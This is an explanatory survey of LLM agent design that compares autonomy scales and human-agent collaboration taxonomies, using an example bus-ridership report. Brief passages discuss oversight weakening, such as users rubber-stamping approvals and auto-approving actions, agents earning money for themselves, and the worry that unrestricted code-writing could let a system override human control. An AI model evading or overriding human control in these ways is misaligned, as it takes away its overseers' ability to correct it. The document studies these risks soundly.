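# Human-Agent Collaboration and AI Autonomy as Design Goals for Language Model Agents

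## LLM agents and the two goals for designing them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that responds to text with text, using patterns it learned from very large collections of writing. An LLM agent is a system that uses such a model to pursue a goal over several steps. The model chooses an action, a tool such as a web browser or a spreadsheet program carries it out, and the model receives the result before choosing the next action. A chatbot can explain a company's rules on travel expenses, but an agent can also read the receipts, fill in the expense form and submit it.

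People who build agents have to decide how much to involve the user. They can aim for autonomy, in which the agent is designed to act without its user's involvement, or for a human-agent system, in which people provide information, feedback or control while the agent works. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, argued that human-agent systems should come first. Many developers are already pursuing autonomy, but some researchers think full autonomy should never be a goal. Autonomy is separate from capability, which is what an agent can accomplish, so a very capable agent may still have to ask before every step.

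### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle of steps that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, follows. Agents for other kinds of work follow the same cycle.

1. The user states a goal. The software around the model puts that goal into a prompt, together with standing instructions, a list of the available tools and some facts about the computer.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces one of two things: a final message to the user, or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder.
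3. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs it and adds the output to the end of the prompt.
4. The model reads the longer prompt and responds again, now with the result in view.
5. The cycle stops when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. Control then returns to the user. The message may report finished work, or it may be a question.

An agent can make hundreds of tool calls between receiving a request and sending its final message. Each call lengthens the prompt, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so Codex replaces a long history with a condensed version.

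Planning happens inside this cycle. Codex has a tool only for writing and updating a plan. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, published in April 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gives the example of an agent handling receipts from a business trip. The agent plans to transcribe each photo, pull out the amount and the vendor, choose a category and submit the claim. Then the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent does not know the cap, so it may stop and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. If the user agrees, it reads the policy, changes the plan and continues.

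Anthropic divides an agent into the model, the tools, the environment, and the harness, which is the set of instructions and guardrails the model operates under. (Bolin uses "harness" for the software that runs the loop.) Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, add the person or institution that delegates the task, and they treat the whole combination as the thing to evaluate. They point out that a strong model may have no authority to act, while a weak one may hold broad credentials. Much of an agent's autonomy therefore comes from its harness. For example, without any change to the model, a rule against submitting claims without confirmation turns an autonomous expenses agent into one that waits for its user.

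### Where a person can enter the loop

An agent has a human in the loop when a person takes part in its operation by informing, approving, correcting or stopping it. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) describes another sense of the phrase used by machine-learning researchers, in which people label examples or judge outputs to improve the model. Someone who labels data may never see the tasks the model later performs. With LLM agents, the person usually takes part in the task itself.

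A user can step in at five points. The first is before the agent starts, when the user writes the goal and sets limits. In Anthropic's apps, a user can mark each kind of action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked, so that the agent reads a calendar freely but asks before it sends an invitation. The second is when the agent has a plan. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a Plan Mode that lays out the intended steps, and the user can edit them and approve the whole plan before anything happens. The third is before a single action, when the software can ask the user for approval and wait for an answer. This gives the user close control, but a task may need dozens of actions, and Anthropic concedes that users sometimes stop paying attention to the prompts.

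During the run, the user can correct or stop the agent, and the agent can pause to ask a question. At the end, the user checks the result. Zhu and Cai observe that checking and correcting the result is easier for programmers than for most people, because version control shows every changed line, tests catch some of the faults, and a bad change is often reversible. A check at the end cannot undo some actions, such as sending an e-mail.

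Some systems involve the user at several of these points. In Magentic-UI, a research prototype that Zhu and Cai review, the user and the agent draft the plan together, guards hold back certain actions for approval, and the user can verify the final answer. Zhu and Cai consider its tests informative, but not enough to establish that supervision with so many approvals stays effective over long periods.

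### One task, done two ways

Suppose an analyst at a city transport authority needs a report on whether free bus travel makes people drive less. Writing it requires searching the web for what happened in other cities, analyzing the authority's own passenger counts, and buying a 40-dollar journal article.

With an autonomous agent, the analyst types the request, attaches the file of counts and does something else. The agent searches, collects a dozen studies and reaches the paid article. It can't pay, so it works from the free summary and says so in a note. The passenger counts jump in 2022. The agent finds no explanation in the file, treats the jump as real growth, writes a short program to fit a trend, draws a chart and drafts the text. The analyst comes back to a finished report that took five minutes of attention, plus whatever time it takes to check. A builder who wanted a better report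 could give the agent a payment card and a budget, so that it could read the whole article, still without involving anybody.

In a human-agent system, the agent shows its plan first. The analyst strikes out the cities where only students travel free and explains that the numbers jump because the authority installed new passenger counters in 2022, a fact missing from the file. When it reaches the paid article, the agent stops and asks the analyst, who downloads a copy through a library subscription. Later, an approval prompt appears when the agent tries to upload the counts to an outside statistics service. The analyst refuses, so the agent does the calculation on the local machine. The analyst then reads the draft and questions one figure, which the agent corrects.

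The second report avoids a serious error about the trend, but it took perhaps an hour of the analyst's day, and the agent sat idle through a long meeting while it waited for an answer to its question about the article. The analyst could also have been wrong about the date. If the new counters had arrived in 2021, the agent would have used the wrong date in everything that followed. Zhu and Cai note that delegation in practice keeps reversing direction in this way, with the person giving the agent a goal and the agent asking the person for missing information, credentials or approval.

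### The two goals and three positions on them

Under the autonomy goal, a design improves when a finished task takes less of the user's time. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, from August 2025, likens an agent to a "virtual collaborator" that handles a complex project from start to finish while the user attends to other things. An article on "loop engineering" from the technical publisher O'Reilly describes how programmers now write a stopping condition, such as all the tests passing, and leave the agent to work. After every turn, a second, smaller model checks whether the condition holds, so that the agent does not grade its own work.

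Zou and colleagues would instead judge a system by how well it works with people. Adding approval prompts would not be enough to meet that standard. Wu and Or (2025), in *Towards Open Complex Human—AI Agents Collaboration System for Problem-Solving and Knowledge Management*, reserve the word "collaboration" for work in which each side influences the other, and call parallel effort by largely independent parties "cooperation". Clicking "allow" hardly meets their definition of collaboration, but the analyst's remark about the new counters does, because it changed the analysis.

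One product can serve both goals. Codex, for example, has a command that keeps it working until a condition is met, and its prompt contains instructions on when to ask the user for permission. The disagreement over what builders should aim for, and when, has produced three positions.

Supporters of autonomy now would hand over whole tasks already. They point to lower labour costs, speed, easy scaling and work around the clock.

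Supporters of collaboration first make the priority claim, that builders should develop human-agent systems before they give agents greater autonomy. Zou and colleagues argue that full autonomy is premature in complex real-world settings because agents are not reliable enough, instructions can be ambiguous and legal responsibility is unclear. They also expect the right amount of human involvement to shrink as AI improves, so their claim is about the order of development.

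Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, reject full autonomy at any time. They argue that risks to people grow as users give up control, and they prefer semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints, whereas Zou and colleagues define an autonomous agent as one that completes tasks without human intervention. Because these definitions differ, someone could oppose autonomy in one sense and accept it in the other.

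### The question before LLM agents

Engineers were dividing work between people and machines long before language models existed. In a 1951 study of air traffic control, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed what people and machines each do better. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, whose writings Wu and Or discuss, stressed that machines depend on people for their objectives.

Tong traces the choice between a partner and a tool to two texts of the early 1960s. J.C.R. Licklider's "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960) described thinking with a computer as one thinks with a colleague. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and the computer would do the routine work in between. Douglas Engelbart's 1962 report on augmenting human intellect described a system of tools, language, methods and training that the person controls. Later work complicated both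 views. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automating the easy parts of a job leaves the operator with the hard ones. More recently, in Tong's account, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued that designers can combine high automation with high human control, as in a digital camera that handles light and focus while the photographer controls the picture.

Mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the person or the software may take the next step, came closest to today's agents. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft published principles for them in 1999, along with a program called LookOut. LookOut estimated from incoming e-mail how likely the user was to want to arrange a meeting. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

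Such work remained a minor part of the field. Kambhampati (2019), in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, recalled that AI had swung between augmenting people and replacing them, and that its famous successes, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, mostly came from systems that worked far from people or competed against them. Researchers were reluctant partly because they worried that including a person was cheating, since the person might be doing the intelligent part. Many early human-in-the-loop systems did rely on people to do what the software could not.

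Language models changed this by providing a general way to choose the next action. Zhu and Cai pick out several early systems, most from 2023. ReAct, from late 2022, alternated written reasoning with actions and their results. Toolformer learned when to call other programs. Reflexion saved written feedback on its failures to use in the next attempt, and Voyager built a library of working code for playing Minecraft. AutoGen let programmers assemble groups of agents, each backed by a model, a tool or a person.

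These agents were weak at first. In the original study of WebArena, which tests agents on working copies of websites, the best agent completed 14% of the tasks and people completed 78%. On OSWorld, which uses ordinary desktop software, the best agent scored below 12.2%, compared with 72.4% for people. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that a new agent scored 38.1% on OSWorld, but said it was too unreliable for automating an operating system and recommended human oversight. Mitchell et al. and Zou et al. published their papers within the next few months.

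### What agents can do in late 2026

Agents are now far stronger. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, can research online, analyse scientific data, plot the results and fill in forms, which covers most of the bus report. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the desktop test, taking about 40 minutes a task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long people need to do it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's figures on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the latest models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Earlier in November, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step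 above Fable 5.1, an earlier Claude model, on tasks whose success is easy to check.

Work that calls for judgment lags behind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays two results from METR's update. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. They also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The research group Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average; in an earlier, smaller attempt by a colleague, AI had failed every task. A month later Epoch tested six models, among them the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None of them met the standard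 that Epoch sets for its employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

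## What autonomy means and how it is graded

The scores and task lengths that METR and Epoch AI publish measure capability rather than autonomy, which researchers define in two ways. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes it as the capacity to act without external direction or control. Only the first definition separates autonomy from capability. An agent that could finish a task alone but has to ask before every step has very little autonomy by that definition, but is autonomous by the second.

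Some definitions of "agent" already assume autonomy. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition. They quote OpenAI's, which describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Under that definition, an agent with little autonomy sounds like a contradiction.

Agency is the range of actions open to a system, and it depends mostly on its tools. Feng and colleagues contrast two agents. The first can only call a calculator, but it runs continuously in the background of an application and processes large volumes of calculations without supervision, so it has low agency and high autonomy. The second has many tools and stops to ask its user for feedback, so it has higher agency and lower autonomy. A developer worried about an agent can therefore remove some of its tools, make it ask for feedback more often, or both.

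*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) grades agency in five steps. At the lowest, a model only works on the text it receives. At the next three, an agent can use safe local tools, such as code in a sandbox (a sealed-off part of a computer), then read outside sources, then make changes that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft. At the highest, it can make payments or file final documents. The scheme treats reversibility as part of agency. A person's approval lowers the agent's autonomy, but it doesn't make a payment any easier to reverse.

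### Five roles for the user

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlled undersea machines. The car industry later introduced its levels of driving automation. For LLM agents, the framework adopts the scale of Feng and colleagues, who base each level on the user's role.

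To show that the role can change while everything else stays the same, Feng and colleagues imagine one agent with a fixed model, fixed tools and a computer it shares with the user. The user always asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and does much of it. The agent acts only when called, or makes a suggestion and waits. For example, it suggests queries when the user opens a search engine. The user keeps control throughout. Feng and colleagues put Microsoft Copilot at this level.

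At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it directly, and they divide the work and do their parts in parallel. In the example, the agent does the reading and the user does the data analysis. The user can change anything the agent has produced and can take over at any time, for instance if the agent gets stuck in an endless search for papers.

A level 3 agent does most of the planning and the work, and the user is a consultant who supplies expertise and preferences. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may not be able to edit its work or take over. For example, a user who wants to put off the data analysis has to ask the agent to rewrite the plan.

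At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent shows the user its plan for information only, then carries it out, stopping when it lacks a password, hits a failure it can't fix, or needs approval for a consequential action. The user controls the agent by refusing approval, and can specify beforehand which actions need permission. Before writing up the results, a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it, whereas a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report.

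At level 5 the user is an observer. The agent plans, acts, makes every decision and works around obstacles by itself. The user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch, but cannot affect the work in any other way. Feng and colleagues' examples are Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, a system for automating research.

Real agents often mix these roles. In the collaborative version of the bus report, the analyst edits the plan as a collaborator, explains the new passenger counters as a consultant, and refuses an upload as an approver. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the scale to 30 products, using public documentation and no tests of its own, and found that most span several levels. A level therefore describes an agent in a particular mode better than it describes a product. An ordinary chat can be at level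 1 while the "deep research" mode of the same product is somewhere from 3 to 5. Platforms for building business agents are at level 1 or 2 while someone designs the agent, but the finished agent often runs at 3 to 5, starting work whenever an e-mail arrives or a database changes.

### Five levels of control over the program

Mitchell and colleagues also have five levels, but theirs depend on how much of the program's behaviour the model determines.

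| Level | What the model does | What people control | What the system controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces output that has no effect on how the program runs | Everything | Nothing |
| Router | Chooses between paths through the program | How functions work | When they run |
| Tool call | Determines how functions run | Which functions run | How they run |
| Multi-step agent | Decides whether to continue and what to do next | Which functions exist | Which to run, when and how |
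| Fully autonomous agent | Writes new code and runs it | Nothing | Everything |

A simple processor might only print the model's answer on the screen. In a router, a programmer writes two branches, and the model's answer determines which one the program follows. In a tool call, the model supplies the arguments to a function, such as search terms. A multi-step agent makes these calls in a loop and decides when to stop, much as Codex does.

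The people in the table are mostly developers. Mitchell and colleagues explain that at the first four levels, developers control the code that the agent can access, so they can, for example, prevent it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can create security breaches that its developers did not foresee. The levels don't depend on whether a user is watching or has to approve anything, so the calculator agent, which Feng and colleagues consider highly autonomous, would be no higher than the middle of this table if all it does is call one function.

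### Three hard cases

Some coding agents write and run commands but need the user's approval for each one. Claude Code works this way by default, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Feng and colleagues consider an agent's autonomy low if it has to consult its user before each action, and they include approval before actions among the controls required at level 1. But a level 1 user also does the planning, whereas these agents do the planning themselves and the user's role is closer to an approver's. They don't fit level 1 or the approver level well, because the scale ties who plans to how often the agent needs permission, and a developer can set these separately.

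An agent that writes and runs code but waits for permission at every step is fully autonomous according to Mitchell and colleagues' table, because it creates and runs new code. Their text suggests otherwise, because it requires the code to go "beyond predefined constraints", and a rule that nothing runs without approval is a predefined constraint that leaves the user in control. If the table is right, their opposition to full autonomy would cover even this agent. The text is probably closer to what they mean, because they worry that complete freedom to write and run code could let a system override human control.

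Neither scale accounts for whether an agent acts in a sealed environment. Voyager wrote its own code and played Minecraft without help, so it belongs at the top of both, even though it acted inside a game. Feng and colleagues address this separately from their levels, noting that a closed environment may justify building a level 5 agent. Safin and Balta place an agent that only runs code in a sandbox at the second of their five levels of agency, whatever its autonomy.

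Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate what they call efficacy on a separate scale from 0 to 5. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its environment with how much that environment matters, so an agent with nearly full control of a simulation gets a 3, the same as an agent with only minor effects in the physical world. They think full autonomy is undesirable unless the agent's efficacy is wholly contained and its capabilities are also limited and robustly aligned, meaning that they reliably serve the aims people intend.

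Suppose an agent asks for approval before every consequential action, and its user clicks "allow" each time without reading. Feng and colleagues define autonomy by design, so the agent stays at level 4, even though the clicks stop nothing that a level 5 agent would have done. They list this "rubber stamping" among the open questions about level 4. Some AI companies treat an agent earning money for itself as a warning sign, and Feng and colleagues point out that the risk is similar whether the agent does this alone or needs only a simple approval. The agent's level on Mitchell and colleagues' scale doesn't change either, because the user's attention isn't part of the program.

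Anthropic's looser definition does cover this user. It describes autonomy as a feature of a deployment, which depends on the model's behaviour, the product's design and how the user oversees the work. By that standard, an agent whose user reads nothing is highly autonomous. Some users have Claude Code approve its actions automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of them, and people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Someone who has turned off the prompts but steps in when the work goes wrong may be supervising more closely than someone who approves everything unread.

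### Why "fully autonomous" means different things

The scales also disagree about agents that work unsupervised with a fixed set of tools. HubSpot, a business software company, lets customers create agents by filling in templates. Once an agent is running, a database change can trigger it, and it can work without approval. Staufer and colleagues grade it at level 5, but Mitchell and colleagues would class it as a multi-step agent, and so not fully autonomous, if it can only call functions that somebody has already written.

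Zou and colleagues also require autonomous agents to work in "open-ended real-world environments". That would exclude Voyager, which ranks at the top of both five-level scales. For Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, full autonomy means that a system can perform all tasks without oversight or control. A business agent that handles one kind of task is not fully autonomous by this definition, even if nobody oversees it.

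Even people who use the same scale can disagree about its top level. Feng and colleagues give the level 5 user only the logs and the off switch, but in Safin and Balta's adaptation the person "can intervene". A programmer who leaves Claude Code working for an hour can still interrupt it, which rules out level 5 on the original scale but not on the adapted one.

These differences affect what counts as evidence. Zou and colleagues give GitHub Copilot and Manus, a general-purpose agent, as examples of autonomous agents. In the same month, Feng and colleagues put GitHub's Copilot agent at level 3 and Manus at level 4. A failure by Manus could therefore support Zou and colleagues' case against autonomous agents, but on Feng and colleagues' scale it would be a failure of an agent that still has a human approver.

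The conclusions differ too. Someone who accepts Mitchell and colleagues' position could, without contradiction, let the HubSpot agent run unattended, because it doesn't write code. Zou and colleagues' objections apply to that agent, because no person takes part in its work, but not to a coding agent that waits for approval. Anyone arguing against "full autonomy" has to specify whether they oppose the absence of a user, the freedom to write code, or the lack of any oversight.

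### Can developers choose autonomy independently of capability?

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from decisions about capability. Their example is an imagined agent that works at all five levels with the same model and tools. They add that a weak agent can work autonomously if its task is simple and well defined.

Some companies already choose this way. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe how ExxonMobil, where they work, grades each system once for what it can do and once for what it may do. One system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do the whole job by itself, but a person approves consequential repairs because a bad one could corrupt other data. Another helps engineers review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision,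 but it may only give advice, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. Zheng and colleagues don't compare the results with what the same systems would have done with more autonomy, so what the company loses by restricting them is unknown.

Usage data also suggest that autonomy doesn't simply follow capability. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. If capability alone were responsible, the figure should have jumped with each new model, but it rose smoothly. The measure is rough because a faster model finishes the same work sooner and a more ambitious request takes longer. The data also come from a single product.

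Capability still limits the choice. In ExxonMobil's scheme, a system's capability grade sets its maximum level of autonomy. That rule is awkward for systems like the calculator agent, which would get a low capability grade but can safely run alone. Zheng and colleagues accept that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tightly limited scope. The right level of autonomy seems to depend on whether the agent can do the particular job reliably, and general capability is only a rough guide to that.

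Levels 3 and 4 of Feng and colleagues' scale also require the agent to recognise when the user's opinion would help or when an action is consequential. A developer can demand approval for every command, or for none, without relying on the model's judgment. Fixed rules can also cover obvious cases, such as login screens, but Feng and colleagues admit that an agent may find it hard to tell which other actions are consequential. Safin and Balta make a similar distinction between a checkpoint, where the agent always stops, and escalation, where it stops when it judges that it should. A developer can add a checkpoint to any agent, but escalation works only if the agent can tell when it needs help.

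Measuring autonomy separately from capability is also difficult. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring the code that runs an agent, which avoids the cost and risk of testing the agent on tasks. Feng and colleagues object that code doesn't show how the agent and its user interact. They suggest an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If it fails, a user gives it approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until it succeeds. The agent's level depends on the least user involvement it needed to succeed.

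This test makes an agent's level depend partly on its capability. Suppose an agent passes only with a user's advice, and its developer then installs a stronger model that passes alone. The agent would move from level 3 to level 5 even though nobody had changed how it interacts with its user. Design still matters, because an agent whose software blocks every action until someone approves it would fail the first round however good its model was. The test can show how much help an agent needs, but that may differ from how much user involvement its developer designed for.

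Agency restricts the choice in another way. Safin and Balta argue that more autonomy leaves people fewer chances to correct errors, so developers have to limit the agent to actions it can handle reliably by itself. They consider it workable for an agent to scan new legislation continuously and post briefings on an internal dashboard, because it can't change any official record. An agent that updates such records can also be workable if a person triggers each step. They expect the most trouble from an agent that files contracts from start to finish without anyone signing off on the steps. Their diagram of these trade-offs is a sketch that isn't based on measurements. The law sometimes imposes a similar limit. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for uses it classifies as high-risk, so a developer in one of those areas can't freely choose level 5, even for a very capable agent.

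## The parts of a human-agent system

A developer who stops short of full autonomy must decide what the user will do, when, and how the user and the agent will exchange messages. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), who also argued for putting collaboration first, catalogue these choices in *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*. They classify 50 systems by their parts and count design choices across 61 papers. The survey was first posted in May 2025 and appeared the next year in the Findings of ACL, a publication of the main computational linguistics conference.

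They define a human-agent system as an interactive framework in which people "actively provide additional information, feedback, or control" while interacting with an LLM agent, to improve its performance, reliability and safety. Information is whatever the agent lacks or can't reliably infer, such as a password, a budget or the meaning of an ambiguous request. Feedback is a judgment on the agent's work, from a thumbs-up to a rewritten paragraph. Control is the authority to override, redirect or stop the agent. In the bus report, the analyst gives information by explaining the new passenger counters, gives feedback by questioning a figure, and exercises control by refusing the upload.

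Information, feedback and control can overlap. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) finds that people step in while an agent uses the web to correct an error, refine a preference or take over a step. Correcting an error is feedback and taking over is control, but refining a preference can be both feedback and information. A traveller who asks for a window seat after seeing the agent's choice, for example, is correcting the agent and telling it something new. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests from largely the same group as the survey, separates the categories more clearly. It replaces information with clarification, which settles the input before the agent commits to a choice. Feedback then applies to the agent's output and control to its actions. The request for a window seat is clarification if it comes before the agent chooses and feedback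 if it comes after.

Zou and colleagues call synergy the core idea, because people's judgment should complement the agent's speed and recall. However, their definition requires only the aim of improving the results, so a system still qualifies if its user makes them worse.

### The five components

The environment is the physical or simulated space that people and agents share. It may hold one or more people and one or more agents. Attentive Support, for example, lets a single agent help a group of people and stay silent when speaking would disturb them. Profiles describe the participants. An agent may be a general assistant or a specialist in a field such as medicine. Zou and colleagues call people "lazy" if they give little more than ratings and "informative" if they explain, demonstrate or take over part of the task. The same person could be either, depending on the task and the time available.

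The second component is feedback, which comes in four types:

- Evaluative feedback is a verdict, such as a score, a yes or no, or a choice between two drafts. It is easy to give but tells the agent little about what to change.
- Corrective feedback is a direct edit. PRELUDE, a writing system, infers a user's preferences from the changes that the user makes to its drafts. Edits are informative, but they take more effort.
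- Guidance consists of instructions, demonstrations or critiques. AutoManual, for instance, can start from a person's demonstration of a task.
- Implicit feedback is what an agent infers from behaviour. In VeriPlan, an agent could work out a user's priorities from how the user moves the sliders on the screen. This costs the user nothing, but the agent may misread it.

Feedback also varies in granularity. Holistic feedback covers the whole result, so the agent has to guess which part was wrong. Segment-level feedback is about one part, as when a user of PDFChatAnnotator corrects a single annotation in a document. Finally, feedback can come before, during or after the task. In Ask-before-Plan, people can criticise a plan before the agent acts on it, which may prevent a serious mistake. InterruptBench tests how well agents handle people intervening during the task. Feedback after the task can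 only help with later tasks. AdaPlanner, for example, stores successful plans as skills for future use.

The third component is the type of interaction. Some systems involve competition, in which the participants' goals conflict, or a mixture of competition and cooperation. People and agents have played the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, a game in which both do well if they cooperate but each is tempted to betray the other. Nearly all the systems involve collaboration, which has four subtypes:

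- In delegation, a person gives instructions at the start and the agent carries them out alone. Someone tells it to update an inventory and leaves.
- In supervision, the agent does the work while a person watches and can intervene. The agent checks the wiring and the person monitors it.
- In cooperation, each does part of the same job. The agent holds a frame steady while the person guides it into place.
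- In coordination, they arrange their actions to avoid getting in each other's way. The agent waits until the laboratory is empty before cleaning it.

The fourth component, orchestration, covers the order and timing of actions. Participants may take turns or act simultaneously, and they may work synchronously, expecting immediate replies, or asynchronously, answering when it suits them. DPT-Agent acts at the same time as its human partner, using a fast process for immediate moves and a slower one for reasoning. Collaborative Gym, a research platform for tasks such as trip planning, lets the person and the agent act without waiting for a turn and doesn't require immediate replies, although Zou and colleagues classify it as turn-taking.

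The fifth part is communication, which has a structure and a mode. In a centralized structure, one participant manages all exchanges. In a decentralized one, participants communicate directly, and in a hierarchical one, those at higher levels direct those below. The mode may be conversation, observation or a shared message pool. A tutoring system uses observation when it watches a student solve problems and offers help without asking questions. MetaGPT uses a message pool, where agents post their work and collect what they need from others.

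Most of these possibilities are rare in practice, and the typical human-agent system in this literature is a chat. Of the 61 papers, 90% describe systems in which participants take turns, 79% describe synchronous systems, and 89% describe systems that use conversation.

Besides the five components, Zou and colleagues use the Human Agency Scale, which Shao and colleagues devised in 2025 to compare tasks across occupations. Higher levels mean more human involvement, the reverse of Feng and colleagues' levels of autonomy. At A1 the agent does everything, at A2 it needs people only at key points, and at A3 the two are equal partners. At A4 the agent needs substantial human input, and at A5 the task depends on a person throughout. Zou and colleagues call the first two levels automation and the other three augmentation.

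The definition of A3 adds that the partners outperform either one alone. The amount of human involvement doesn't guarantee this result. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) keeps the wording about outperforming in the question it uses to classify conversations. A conversation may show that two parties shared the work, but not how well either would have done alone.

### The bus report under every heading

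The two versions of the transport analyst's report can both be classified in this way.

| Heading | Collaborative version | Autonomous version |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The web and the authority's computer; one person, one agent | The same |
| Profiles | Informative user, general assistant | User who gives little guidance, general assistant |
| Feedback type | Corrective (striking out cities); guidance (explaining the counters, questioning a figure) | Guidance (the request itself) |
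| Granularity | Mostly segment-level | Holistic |
| Phase | Before and during the task | Before the task |
| Interaction type | Supervision, with some cooperation | Delegation |
| Order | Taking turns | Taking turns |
| Timing | Synchronous, then asynchronous during the analyst's meeting | Asynchronous |
| Communication structure | Unclear | Unclear |
| Communication mode | Conversation | Conversation |
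| Human Agency Scale | A2 or A3 | A1 |

Some of these entries are hard to classify. Much office work has no obvious place under "environment", because the web and a real spreadsheet are neither simulations nor part of the physical world in the ordinary sense. The analyst's question about the figure counts as feedback during the task rather than after it, because the agent corrected the report in response.

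The refusal to allow the upload doesn't appear under feedback type because it is control. Zou and colleagues classify human action and control as a subtype of implicit feedback, but a refusal is explicit. HAS-Bench avoids this problem by treating control as a separate channel.

Communication structure means little when there are only two participants. Collaborative Gym, SWEET-RL and RECODE-H each pair one person with one agent, yet the survey by Zou and colleagues classifies the first as decentralized, the second as centralized and the third as hierarchical. The survey reports that 66% of the papers use a decentralized structure and takes this as a sign of a trend towards autonomous behaviour. That conclusion is weak if the labels are partly arbitrary for pairs.

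### Is delegation collaboration?

The autonomous version fits the taxonomy almost as well as the collaborative one, which is a problem because the survey presents human-agent systems as an alternative to autonomous agents. It fits because Zou and colleagues count delegation as collaboration, even though they describe the agent as completing the task independently once it has its instructions. Every agent gets its goal from somewhere, and if supplying that goal is enough for collaboration, the analyst who types a request and does nothing more is collaborating too.

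The Human Agency Scale has the same difficulty. Zou and colleagues write that systems at A1 and A2 typically use delegation, but a system at A1 has no human involvement, so it can't meet their definition of a human-agent system. In HAS-Bench, Wu and colleagues use A1 as a baseline without a person and compare A3 and A4 against it, which makes more sense than treating full automation as a form of collaboration.

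The survey lists delegation as the only subtype for ten of the 50 systems. It describes delegation as giving instructions upfront, but only two of the ten, Drive as You Speak and TaPA, are recorded as having human input only before the task. The other eight are recorded as having feedback during the task, so they don't fit that description, though they may well involve collaboration. One of the eight is DigiRL, a method for training agents to control devices, whose paper has "autonomous reinforcement learning" in its title.

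People who delegate tasks to an agent often supervise it as well. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use coding agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each. They identified seven stages in the developers' work: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching the agent, fixing code by hand, and updating material to reuse later. The researchers showed the developers an older model of supervision before asking them to draw their own workflows. This may have influenced the drawings, though the researchers also checked the drawings against what they had seen.

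A stricter definition can preserve the contrast with autonomous agents. A human-agent system could be one designed for people to contribute after the agent has started, in ways that can change what it does. This would include supervision but exclude pure delegation. An emergency stop button would not be enough, since Feng and colleagues' level 5 agents have one. Wu and Or's requirement that each side influence the other would also exclude pure delegation, along with some of what the survey calls cooperation, if the two sides only do their parts in parallel.

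The position paper's definition is less strict than the survey's. Zou and colleagues define a human-agent system as a collaborative framework in which people and LLM agents "interact to accomplish tasks". This leaves out the three contributions, and even typing a request is an interaction. They restore the contrast in the next sentence by adding that people stay in the loop to inform, give feedback and take control, but the definition doesn't require any of this. One of their examples also makes the distinction less clear. They describe GitHub Copilot as an autonomous agent that works with "minimal developer input", which would put it at A2 in the survey, among human-agent systems.

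The priority claim is meaningful only if some ways of using an agent don't count as human-agent systems. Under the loose definition, a company that lets customers hand whole jobs to an agent is already building human-agent systems, so it wouldn't have to change anything to follow the claim.

### Three ways to build one

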